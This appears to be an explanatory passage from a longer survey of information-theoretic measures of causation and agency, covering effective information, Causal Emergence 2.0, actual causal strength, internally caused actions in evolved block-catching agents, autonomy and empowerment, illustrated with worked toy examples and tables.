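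### Do other measures agree?

To test whether effective information (EI) is an unusual measure, *Consilience in Causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2025) compared more than a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. The test system had eight states in two groups of four. It always moved from one group to the other, so it was perfectly predictable when each group was treated as a single state. Comolatti and Hoel could vary how predictable the individual states were. Every measure showed causal emergence in some conditions, and EI was the most conservative.

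Comolatti and Hoel also varied how often each state was set. The first option was to set all states equally often, which can give absurd results in everyday cases. For example, if a friend forgets to water your plant and it dies, the Queen of England seems equally to blame, since she could have watered it too. The second was to use the frequencies with which the states occur when nobody interferes, but then a system that has settled into a single state seems to have no causes at all. The third was to consider only states similar to the actual one. Comolatti and Hoel found cases of emergence with all three options, and concluded that subjective choices are not the source of emergence.

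This shows that emergence is not peculiar to EI. But the measures are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Comolatti and Hoel also show that nearly all of them combine sufficiency, the probability of the effect given the cause, with necessity, which is high if the effect would have been unlikely without the cause. Several of the measures are identical.

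One of the simplest of these measures, from the philosopher Ellery Eells, illustrates what they have in common. It is the probability of the effect given the cause minus its probability without the cause. In the eight-pad pond, a frog that starts on pad 1 has a 1/7 chance of landing on pad 3. If it starts on one of the other seven pads at random, the chance is 6/49, so starting on pad 1 makes a difference of only 0.02. In the merged description, starting in the cluster raises the frog's chance of being there a minute later from 0 to 1, a difference of 1.

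But we have changed the effect as well as the cause, and "in the cluster" is easier to bring about than "on pad 3". We have also changed the alternative, which is now always the lone pad. Starting on pad 1 rather than the lone pad also makes a difference of 1 to whether the frog ends up in the cluster, so pad 1 is then as strong a cause as the cluster. As with the neuron that fires when at least three inputs are on, much depends on which effect and which alternatives we choose.

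### What Causal Emergence 2.0 changes

Hoel has since revised the theory. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, accepts that critics had a point about setting states equally often, and that the original theory found only one important scale even in systems that seem to work at several. The new version proceeds as follows:

1. **Score each description.** The score is determinism plus specificity, minus 1. Determinism is high if each state has a predictable result, and specificity is high if different states have different results. This equals EI divided by log₂ n, so the number of states no longer counts in a description's favour. (A version based on sufficiency and necessity is also possible.)
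2. **Discard misleading merges.** A coarse description has to give the same probabilities as the finer one, whatever the starting state. Hoel checks this over five time steps and rejects any description that fails.
3. **Choose an endpoint.** This is the description with the highest score. If several tie, it is the one with the most states.
4. **Move towards it gradually.** Starting from the finest description, merge states in as many valid steps as possible and record how much the score rises at each step.
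5. **Add up the gains.** The total is the degree of causal emergence, and each gain is the contribution of that scale.

For the eight-pad pond, we can merge the cluster one pad at a time:

| States in the description | EI in bits | New score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.18 | |
| 7 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
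| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |

The total gain is 0.82, and about half of it comes from the last merge. Hoel calls systems like this top-heavy. He also measures how evenly the gains are spread over the steps and calls this measure emergent complexity. It is about 2.0 bits here and would be 2.6 if all six gains were equal.

The revision answers some of the objections. The second step rules out merging the middle and edge pads, because the merged state, "on the water", would give the wrong chance of reaching the bank from either pad. In the pond with two neighbouring pads, the new score favours merging whether we look every minute or every two. Hoel also no longer claims that the larger scale replaces the smaller one as the cause. He now holds that each scale contributes something, and he compares a single scale to a flat slice through a solid object.

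The gain also no longer depends entirely on how often we set each state. If we merge the cluster but keep using the lone pad one-eighth of the time, EI stays at 0.54 bits, but the new score rises from 0.18 to 0.54 because we divide EI by 1 bit, the most that two states could carry, instead of by 3 bits, the most that eight could.

The new score is roughly the share of a description's distinctions that make a difference to what happens next. Hoel considers a system with two separate groups of four states, like a pond with two clusters of four pads. Merging each group into one state leaves EI at 1 bit, so the old theory found no emergence. The new score rises from 0.33 to 1, and Hoel takes this as evidence that the old theory missed real cases. But the frog's starting position tells us exactly as much about its later position as before. We have only stopped recording which pad it was on within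 a cluster, which made no difference to where it went next.

These distinctions make no difference, and that is an objective fact about the pond. It is less clear why leaving them out should reveal additional causal power. Erasing unneeded details from a map doesn't make it more accurate, though it may make it easier to use.

The modeler also still has choices to make. Hoel recommends setting all the states in a description equally often, although he no longer needs to do so to find emergence. The modeler must decide what counts as the finest description, and whether to simplify it by merging states or in another way, such as leaving some parts out. There may be several routes from the finest description to the endpoint, and Hoel acknowledges that he has no method yet for combining them.

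### Adding a test of prediction

Another response is to require that a coarse description still predict the system's fine-grained states to a set accuracy. Liu and Zhang (2026) report in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that later versions of the theory maximize EI only among descriptions that meet this requirement.

In the pond with two neighbouring pads, we can predict the frog's pad a minute later with 80% accuracy if we know which neighbour it is on, but with at most 50% accuracy if we know only that it is on one of the two. The score in *Causal Emergence 2.0* still favours merging them, but a requirement of 75% accuracy would rule it out. In the eight-pad pond, merging the cluster loses no accuracy, because even someone who knows the frog's exact pad can predict its next one only one time in seven. We would have to set the required accuracy with this limit in mind, or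 no description of that pond would pass.

Researchers can apply this approach to systems whose rules they do not know. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (Yang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a machine-learning method called NIS+, which learns from recorded data how a system changes and then searches for a coarse description with high EI. The interventions take place in the learned model, because nobody has set the real system to all of its states. If some states rarely occur in the data, the result depends on how well the model predicts what would follow them.

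Liu and Zhang conclude more generally that a claim of emergence has to name a property and a way of simplifying the system, because they define emergence as an improvement in a chosen property when we move to a coarser description. The result still depends on the system. In one comparison, they reduced two networks of 450 nodes to nine communities each. Three measures of how well connected a network is rose for the first network and fell for the second, because the original networks had different structures. Choosing the best simplification removes some of the observer's freedom, but somebody first has to decide what "best" means.

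The required accuracy is a choice of the same kind. At a threshold of 75%, the two neighbouring pads are separate causes, but at 45% they become one. A biologist who wants to catch the frog has reason to prefer the higher threshold, while one counting the frogs in each part of the pond can use the lower one.

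## How much of an action can be credited to the agent itself?

Effective information describes how a system behaves across all the states we could put it in. When a person lights a lamp, we may also want to know how much of that particular event came from her. That amount is easy to confuse with how much she could have done. Someone who sits beside the switch all evening without touching it could have lit the lamp, but did nothing. A rock that rolls down a hill and crushes a car does something, though it could not have done anything else.

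### Two lamps with two switches

The question of what caused what on a particular occasion is one of actual causation. Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *What Caused What?*, answer it by working backwards from the effect. For a single output, such as a lamp, the strength of a candidate cause is

causal strength = log₂(p / q)

Here p is the probability that the candidate was in its actual state, given the effect, and q is the same probability without knowing the effect, treating every possible state of the inputs as equally likely. The actual cause is the candidate with the highest strength. If a set of inputs ties with a smaller set inside it, we choose the smaller set.

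Suppose that two switches, A and B, are both on and a lamp is lit. The lamp might work as an AND gate, which needs both switches, or as an OR gate, which needs only one:

| Wiring | Candidate cause | q | p | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | A is on | 1/2 | 1 | 1 bit |
| AND | A and B are both on | 1/4 | 1 | 2 bits |
| OR | A is on | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.415 bits |
| OR | A and B are both on | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.415 bits |

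With the AND gate, the cause is both switches together, at 2 bits. With the OR gate, A, B and the pair all tie at 0.415 bits. The pair is excluded because it is larger, but A and B are still tied, so Albantakis and colleagues say the cause is undetermined.

Most accounts of actual causation would call each switch a cause, whichever way the lamp is wired. Albantakis and colleagues object that the pair is also a candidate, and that we should not count both the pair and its members as causes of the same event. They also measure effects, by working forwards from the switches to the lamp. With the OR gate, turning on either switch raises the lamp's chance of being lit from 3/4 to 1, which is again 0.415 bits. So if two people each press a switch, each of them has an effect on the lamp, even though nothing determines which of them caused it to light. Effects therefore seem more useful than causes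 for deciding whom to thank.

We can apply the same formula to the neuron with five inputs that fires when at least three are on. Sixteen of its 32 input patterns make it fire, and inputs 1, 2 and 4 are all on in four of those 16. If these three inputs are on and the neuron fires, p is 1/4 and q is 1/8, so their strength is 1 bit. Inputs 1 and 2 alone score only 0.81 bits. The exact pattern of all five inputs also scores 1 bit but loses the tie, so the cause is inputs 1, 2 and 4. Potter and Mitchell credited the firing to the fact that at least three inputs were on, but the formula applies only to particular inputs in particular states, so that fact is not a candidate unless we change the variables.

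Unreliable parts weaken a cause. If a finger follows an instruction to press or not to press nine times out of ten, the instruction's causal strength is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, instead of the 1 bit it would have if the finger always obeyed. If the finger slips and does the opposite, the instruction is not a cause of the slip, because it made the slip less likely. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that the slip's cause must be either pure chance or something missing from the model.

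### What we treat as background

Before using the formula, we have to decide which conditions could have been different. Suppose a committee of four passes a motion if at least three members vote for it. A, B and C vote yes, and D votes no. If we treat D's vote as open, there are five ways in which the motion could have passed, and A, B and C all vote yes in two of them. Their joint strength is log₂(0.4/0.125), or 1.68 bits. If D always votes no and we treat that as a background condition, the motion could have passed in only one way, and the strength of the same three votes rises to 3 bits.

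This seems right, since the yes votes matter more if D's opposition is certain. It also isn't just a matter of taste, because there are facts about whether D was open to persuasion. But the record of the vote doesn't contain those facts, so the measurer has to supply them.

The choice can even determine whether someone is a cause. For example, suppose a lamp is lit whenever its upstairs and downstairs switches match, and both are on. If we treat both switches as open, the upstairs switch alone has a strength of 0, because it is on in half of the cases in which the lamp is lit. Only the pair is a cause, with a strength of 1 bit. If we take the downstairs switch as given, the upstairs switch is a cause by itself, also with a strength of 1 bit.

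The formula reflects a choice to count all states of the open variables equally, however often they occur. When a match starts a fire, we usually name the match and not the oxygen, because oxygen is always there. Albantakis and colleagues would name the two together if both were needed. Like proponents of φ, they defend equal weights by arguing that how often a state occurs shouldn't matter. They don't aim to match everyday judgements, and they assume that we already have a complete and correct model of the system.

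### Agents that catch falling blocks

*When is an action caused from within?* (Juel, Comolatti and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to simulated agents to find out how far their actions come from within. Each agent moves left or right along the bottom of a grid, 35 squares wide and 16 high, while a block falls diagonally towards it. It has to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Its brain has up to eight units, each either on or off: two sensors that detect a block overhead, two motors and four hidden units in between.

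The researchers evolved the agents under three conditions. In the baseline condition, the agents had two sensors and had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. In the second, they did the same task with one sensor. In the third, they had two sensors but a harder task, catching sizes 1 and 4 and avoiding sizes 2 and 3. For each condition, the researchers ran evolution 50 times, each time starting with a new population of 100 agents with random genes. In every generation, more successful agents were more likely to have offspring, whose genes mutated. After 30,000 generations, 49 of the 50 baseline runs had reached a success rate of at least 80%, compared with 48 runs with the harder task and 11 with one sensor.

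The analysis of an action starts with the two motors and looks for causes among the sensors and hidden units one step earlier. Each motor's state can have a cause. The two states together can have another, but only if the combination carries information about the past that the separate states do not. Juel and colleagues divide each cause's strength equally among its units. They give an example in which an agent moves right, which gives these figures:

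| What happened | Its cause | Strength in bits | Sensor's part | Hidden units' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor 1 was off | Sensor 2 and hidden unit D | 1.415 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Motor 2 was on | Sensor 2 and hidden units B and C | 0.415 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Both together | Sensor 2 and hidden units B and C | 0.415 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Total | | 2.245 | 0.98 | 1.26 |

The hidden units therefore account for about 56% of the total. The other sensor is connected to both motors but did not help cause this movement. It did help cause the same movement when the agent repeated it 17 steps later, so a wiring diagram alone would not have answered the question.

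The next stage is to look for the causes of these causes. Juel and colleagues take all the units that contributed, find what caused their states a step earlier, and repeat this until only sensors are left or they have gone back 15 steps. Compared with the baseline agents, the others differed as follows:

| Measurement | One sensor | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units in the direct causes | Lower | Higher |
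| Hidden units' strength in the direct causes | Higher | Lower |
| Hidden units' share of the direct causes | Higher | Similar |
| Hidden units' strength along the whole chain | Higher | Higher |
| Hidden units' share of the whole chain | Higher | No higher |
| Length of the chain | Longer | Longer |

How much of an action came from within the agent can mean an amount or a share. Agents with the harder task drew more on their hidden units over the whole causal chain, but they also drew more on their sensors, so the hidden units' share did not rise. Agents with only one sensor had to remember more to make up for the missing one.

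Part of the rise in the hidden units' share may come from how the researchers divide the credit. Hidden units make up two-thirds of the possible causes in agents with two sensors and four hidden units, but four-fifths in agents with one sensor. Even causes made up of randomly chosen units would therefore have a larger hidden share in the one-sensor agents. This does not explain why the hidden units' strength also rose. The one-sensor results also come mainly from the 11 successful runs, whereas the baseline results include nearly all the runs.

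Dividing credit equally also makes the share depend on how many parts do the same job. Suppose a motor turns on only if a sensor and a memory unit are both on. The cause has a strength of 2 bits, and half of it belongs to the memory. Now suppose we add a second memory unit that always agrees with the first, and the motor needs all three to be on. The agent behaves as before, but the cause has a strength of 3 bits and two-thirds of it belongs to memory.

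### Stored inputs and autonomy

A person reads "bread" on a shopping list at home and buys some an hour later. If we look only at the moment before she picks up the loaf, the cause is largely her memory, but that memory came from the list. Juel and colleagues trace causes back partly to handle such cases, but they stop after 15 steps. Their agents are also deterministic, so the starting state of an agent's brain and its later sensor readings fix everything it does. "Caused from within" therefore means that an action drew on information the agent held, not that the agent started a new chain of causes. The agent still differs from a weathervane, which holds no information about yesterday's wind.

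The method also assumes that the causes of a cause are always causes of its effect. A falling branch makes a walker jump aside, and jumping aside saves him, yet few people would say that the branch saved him. Juel and colleagues recognise that philosophers still dispute this assumption. They also chose in advance which units made up the agent, and say that a fuller account would have to explain where an agent's boundary lies.

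Other researchers, including Nils Bertschinger and colleagues, whom Juel and colleagues cite, have tried to measure autonomy with information. One simple measure is how much knowing an agent's present internal state helps us predict its next one, given what its surroundings are doing. The unit that flips whenever it receives a signal scores one bit, because once we know whether a signal is coming, its present position determines the next one. A unit that copies the signal scores zero. But if signals come at random half the time and we leave them out of the calculation, the flipping unit also scores zero, because its next position depends on the signal and its own state together. A jammed switch that stays wherever we put it scores one bit either way, because autonomy in this sense means independence from the surroundings and doesn't require the ability to do anything.

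### An action with a cause at only one scale

In the five-input neuron, the formula credited particular inputs rather than a larger pattern. *A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis, Massari and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which the larger scale seems to add something. The agent again catches or avoids falling blocks, and does so correctly 97.7% of the time. It consists of 72 logic gates, which at the larger scale form two sensors, three hidden units and two motors. Each hidden unit and motor is a group of 10 to 17 gates that takes four ticks to update, and its state is that of its output gate at every fourth tick.

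When the agent moves left, its first motor is on and its second is off. The analysis gives different causes at the two scales:

| What happened | Strength of its cause among the gates | Strength of its cause among the larger units |
|---|---|---|
| First motor was on | 2 bits | 1.30 bits |
| Second motor was off | 0.415 bits | 0.25 bits |
| Both together | No separate cause | 0.35 bits |

At the smaller scale, both output gates are AND gates, with no inputs in common. The first was on because both of its inputs were on, and the second was off because one of its inputs was off. This combination makes the agent go left, but it has no cause of its own one tick earlier. Among the larger units, the combination does have its own cause, made up of one sensor and two of the hidden units. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that the gates let us predict the movement but not explain why the agent made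 it.

However, the two analyses differ in their time steps as well as in the size of their units. Two motors that respond to the same two signals illustrate how much the time step can matter. One turns on if either signal is on, and the other only if both are. The first signal is on and the second is off, so the first motor runs and the second does not. From the state of both motors, we can infer that exactly one signal was on, which gives the actual combination of signals a probability of 1/2. If we infer one signal from each motor separately, the highest probability we can get is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. The combined state of the motors therefore has its own cause, with a strength of log₂(9/8), or 0.17 bits.

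Now suppose that each motor receives the signals through its own pair of relays, which take one tick to pass them on. If we look one tick back, the motors share no inputs, and their combined state has no separate cause. If we look two ticks back, they share the signals again, and the 0.17 bits return without our having merged any units. The block-catching agent may be similar. If so, its action has a cause that we can find only by looking further back, and that cause could lie in the gates.

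A second result is better evidence that the larger scale is a feature of the agent. Albantakis and colleagues traced the causes of the movement back through the gates and added up the causal strengths at each tick. The total peaked every four ticks, at the output gates of the hidden units, which act as bottlenecks for signals. Measurements of the gates alone therefore support the larger units and the longer time step. Because the researchers built the agent from such units, the result shows that the method can recover a structure that is there, but not how common such structures are in animals.

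Integrated information, φ, was also higher for the three larger hidden units than for the 43 gates that make them up. But φ is supposed to describe what a system is for itself, whereas Albantakis and colleagues find the causes of an action from the standpoint of an outside observer with a record of what happened. The agent's hidden units don't contain that record because they have only their present states.

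### What an agent could do

Empowerment measures an agent's options, not what it has done. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings:

empowerment = maximum of I(A; S)

Empowerment is the maximum of I(A; S), the information that the sensor reading S gives about the action A, over all the ways of choosing actions. If each action fully determines the reading, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about.

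Suppose an agent on a grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is, and senses its position. In the open, it can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can reach only three squares, and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If we used all five actions equally often, as we use states when we calculate effective information, we would get 1.37 bits for the corner, because three of the actions leave the agent where it is. Empowerment is the maximum over all distributions of actions, so these duplicates don't affect it.

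An agent has its empowerment values whether or not it moves. Salge and colleagues stress that the agent need not choose its actions in the way that gives the maximum. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) similarly treats this way of choosing as a device for scoring a situation. Empowerment therefore can't measure how much credit an agent deserves for an action.

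Empowerment also doesn't measure whether the agent can get what it wants. The mouse on the icy floor slips the wrong way 25% of the time, so it has 0.19 bits of empowerment over which square it ends up in. If it slipped the wrong way 75% of the time, its empowerment would be the same, because it could aim left to go right. But a mouse that hadn't worked this out would usually end up in the wrong place. Salge and colleagues therefore distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from its own estimate, which depends on how well it understands the world.

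An agent's empowerment depends on its surroundings, such as walls and ice, as well as on the agent itself. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore treats empowerment as a property of the interface between an agent and its environment. This makes it relational, like weight, which depends on both an object and the gravity acting on it.

### How far ahead and how finely

We also have to say how many steps the agent has. Compare the middle of a closed room, three squares by three, with the corner of a large hall:

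| Number of steps | Middle of the small room | Corner of the hall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 squares, 2.32 bits | 3 squares, 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 9 squares, 3.17 bits | 6 squares, 2.58 bits |
| 3 | 9 squares, 3.17 bits | 10 squares, 3.32 bits |

The agent has more options in the room if it has one or two steps, and more in the hall if it has three, so where it has more power depends on the number of steps. Its measured power also depends on whether we count only where it ends up or the path it takes as well. After two steps in the open, it can be on any of 13 squares (3.70 bits), but it can have taken any of 25 paths (4.64 bits). An agent's empowerment may be higher if it can react to what it senses along the way than if it has to choose all its actions in advance.

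The choice of sensor matters as much. An agent that senses only which column it is in has 1.58 bits of empowerment in the open instead of 2.32. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) describes a robot that can push a box but cannot sense where the box is. Pushing the box changes the robot's surroundings but adds nothing to its empowerment. Measuring what the robot can do to the box would require using the box's position instead of the robot's sensor readings.

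As with the dimmer, finer readings raise the figure, and with perfect precision it would have no limit. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) avoids this by adding noise to the sensor, so the result depends partly on how much noise is added. Real sensors are noisy too, and we could measure how noisy they are in a particular animal or robot.

Empowerment, like causal strength, depends on what we hold fixed. Someone at the upstairs switch has one bit of empowerment over the lamp if we take the position of the downstairs switch as given. If we don't, and the downstairs switch is equally likely to be in either position, she has none, because the lamp has a 50% chance of being lit whatever she does.

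A measurer can also mistake something outside the agent for one of its actions. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) simulated a system in which an external schedule alone determined what happened next. The agent had zero empowerment under the correct model, but one bit when the schedule was treated as its choice. The one-bit result was a mistake rather than another legitimate point of view, because changing the agent's real actions would have changed nothing.

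### What each measure takes as given

Every measure so far depends on choices that the measurer makes before calculating anything. A result is robust if it survives reasonable changes to those choices:

| Measure | What the measurer must fix first | What the formula fixes by itself | What would count as a robust result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that a system is an agent | Boundary, possible goals and devices, and the weight of each | Which description predicts the behaviour better | The verdict stays the same when we add plausible devices or let goals change |
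| Intervention test for agents | Boundary and variables | Which variables are decisions and which are goals | The same decisions and goals appear when we add more variables |
| Integrated information (φ) | Smallest units, their possible states, and a version of the formula | Boundary, grain and time step | The 2022 and 2025 formulas pick out the same system |
| Effective information | Boundary, variables, time step and the grains to compare | How often to set each state, and which of those grains scores highest | The same grain wins with other time steps and other ways of setting the states |
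| Causal Emergence 2.0 | Finest description and permitted ways of simplifying it | Which scales contribute, and how much | The same scales contribute when we start from a finer description or take another route |
| Causal strength | Boundary, variables, grain, time step and background conditions | Which set of units is the cause, and how strong it is | The cause stays the same under every plausible choice of background |
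| Share caused from within | Which units are inside, how to divide credit, and how far back to go | Very little beyond the causal strengths | Agents keep the same order when we divide the credit differently or go further back |
| Autonomy | Boundary, variables, time step, and what we know about the surroundings | How much the present internal state tells us about the next | The score stays above zero whether or not we include the surroundings |
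| Empowerment | Possible actions, sensor and its precision, number of steps, and what to hold fixed | How often to use each action | Situations keep the same order over a range of steps and sensors |
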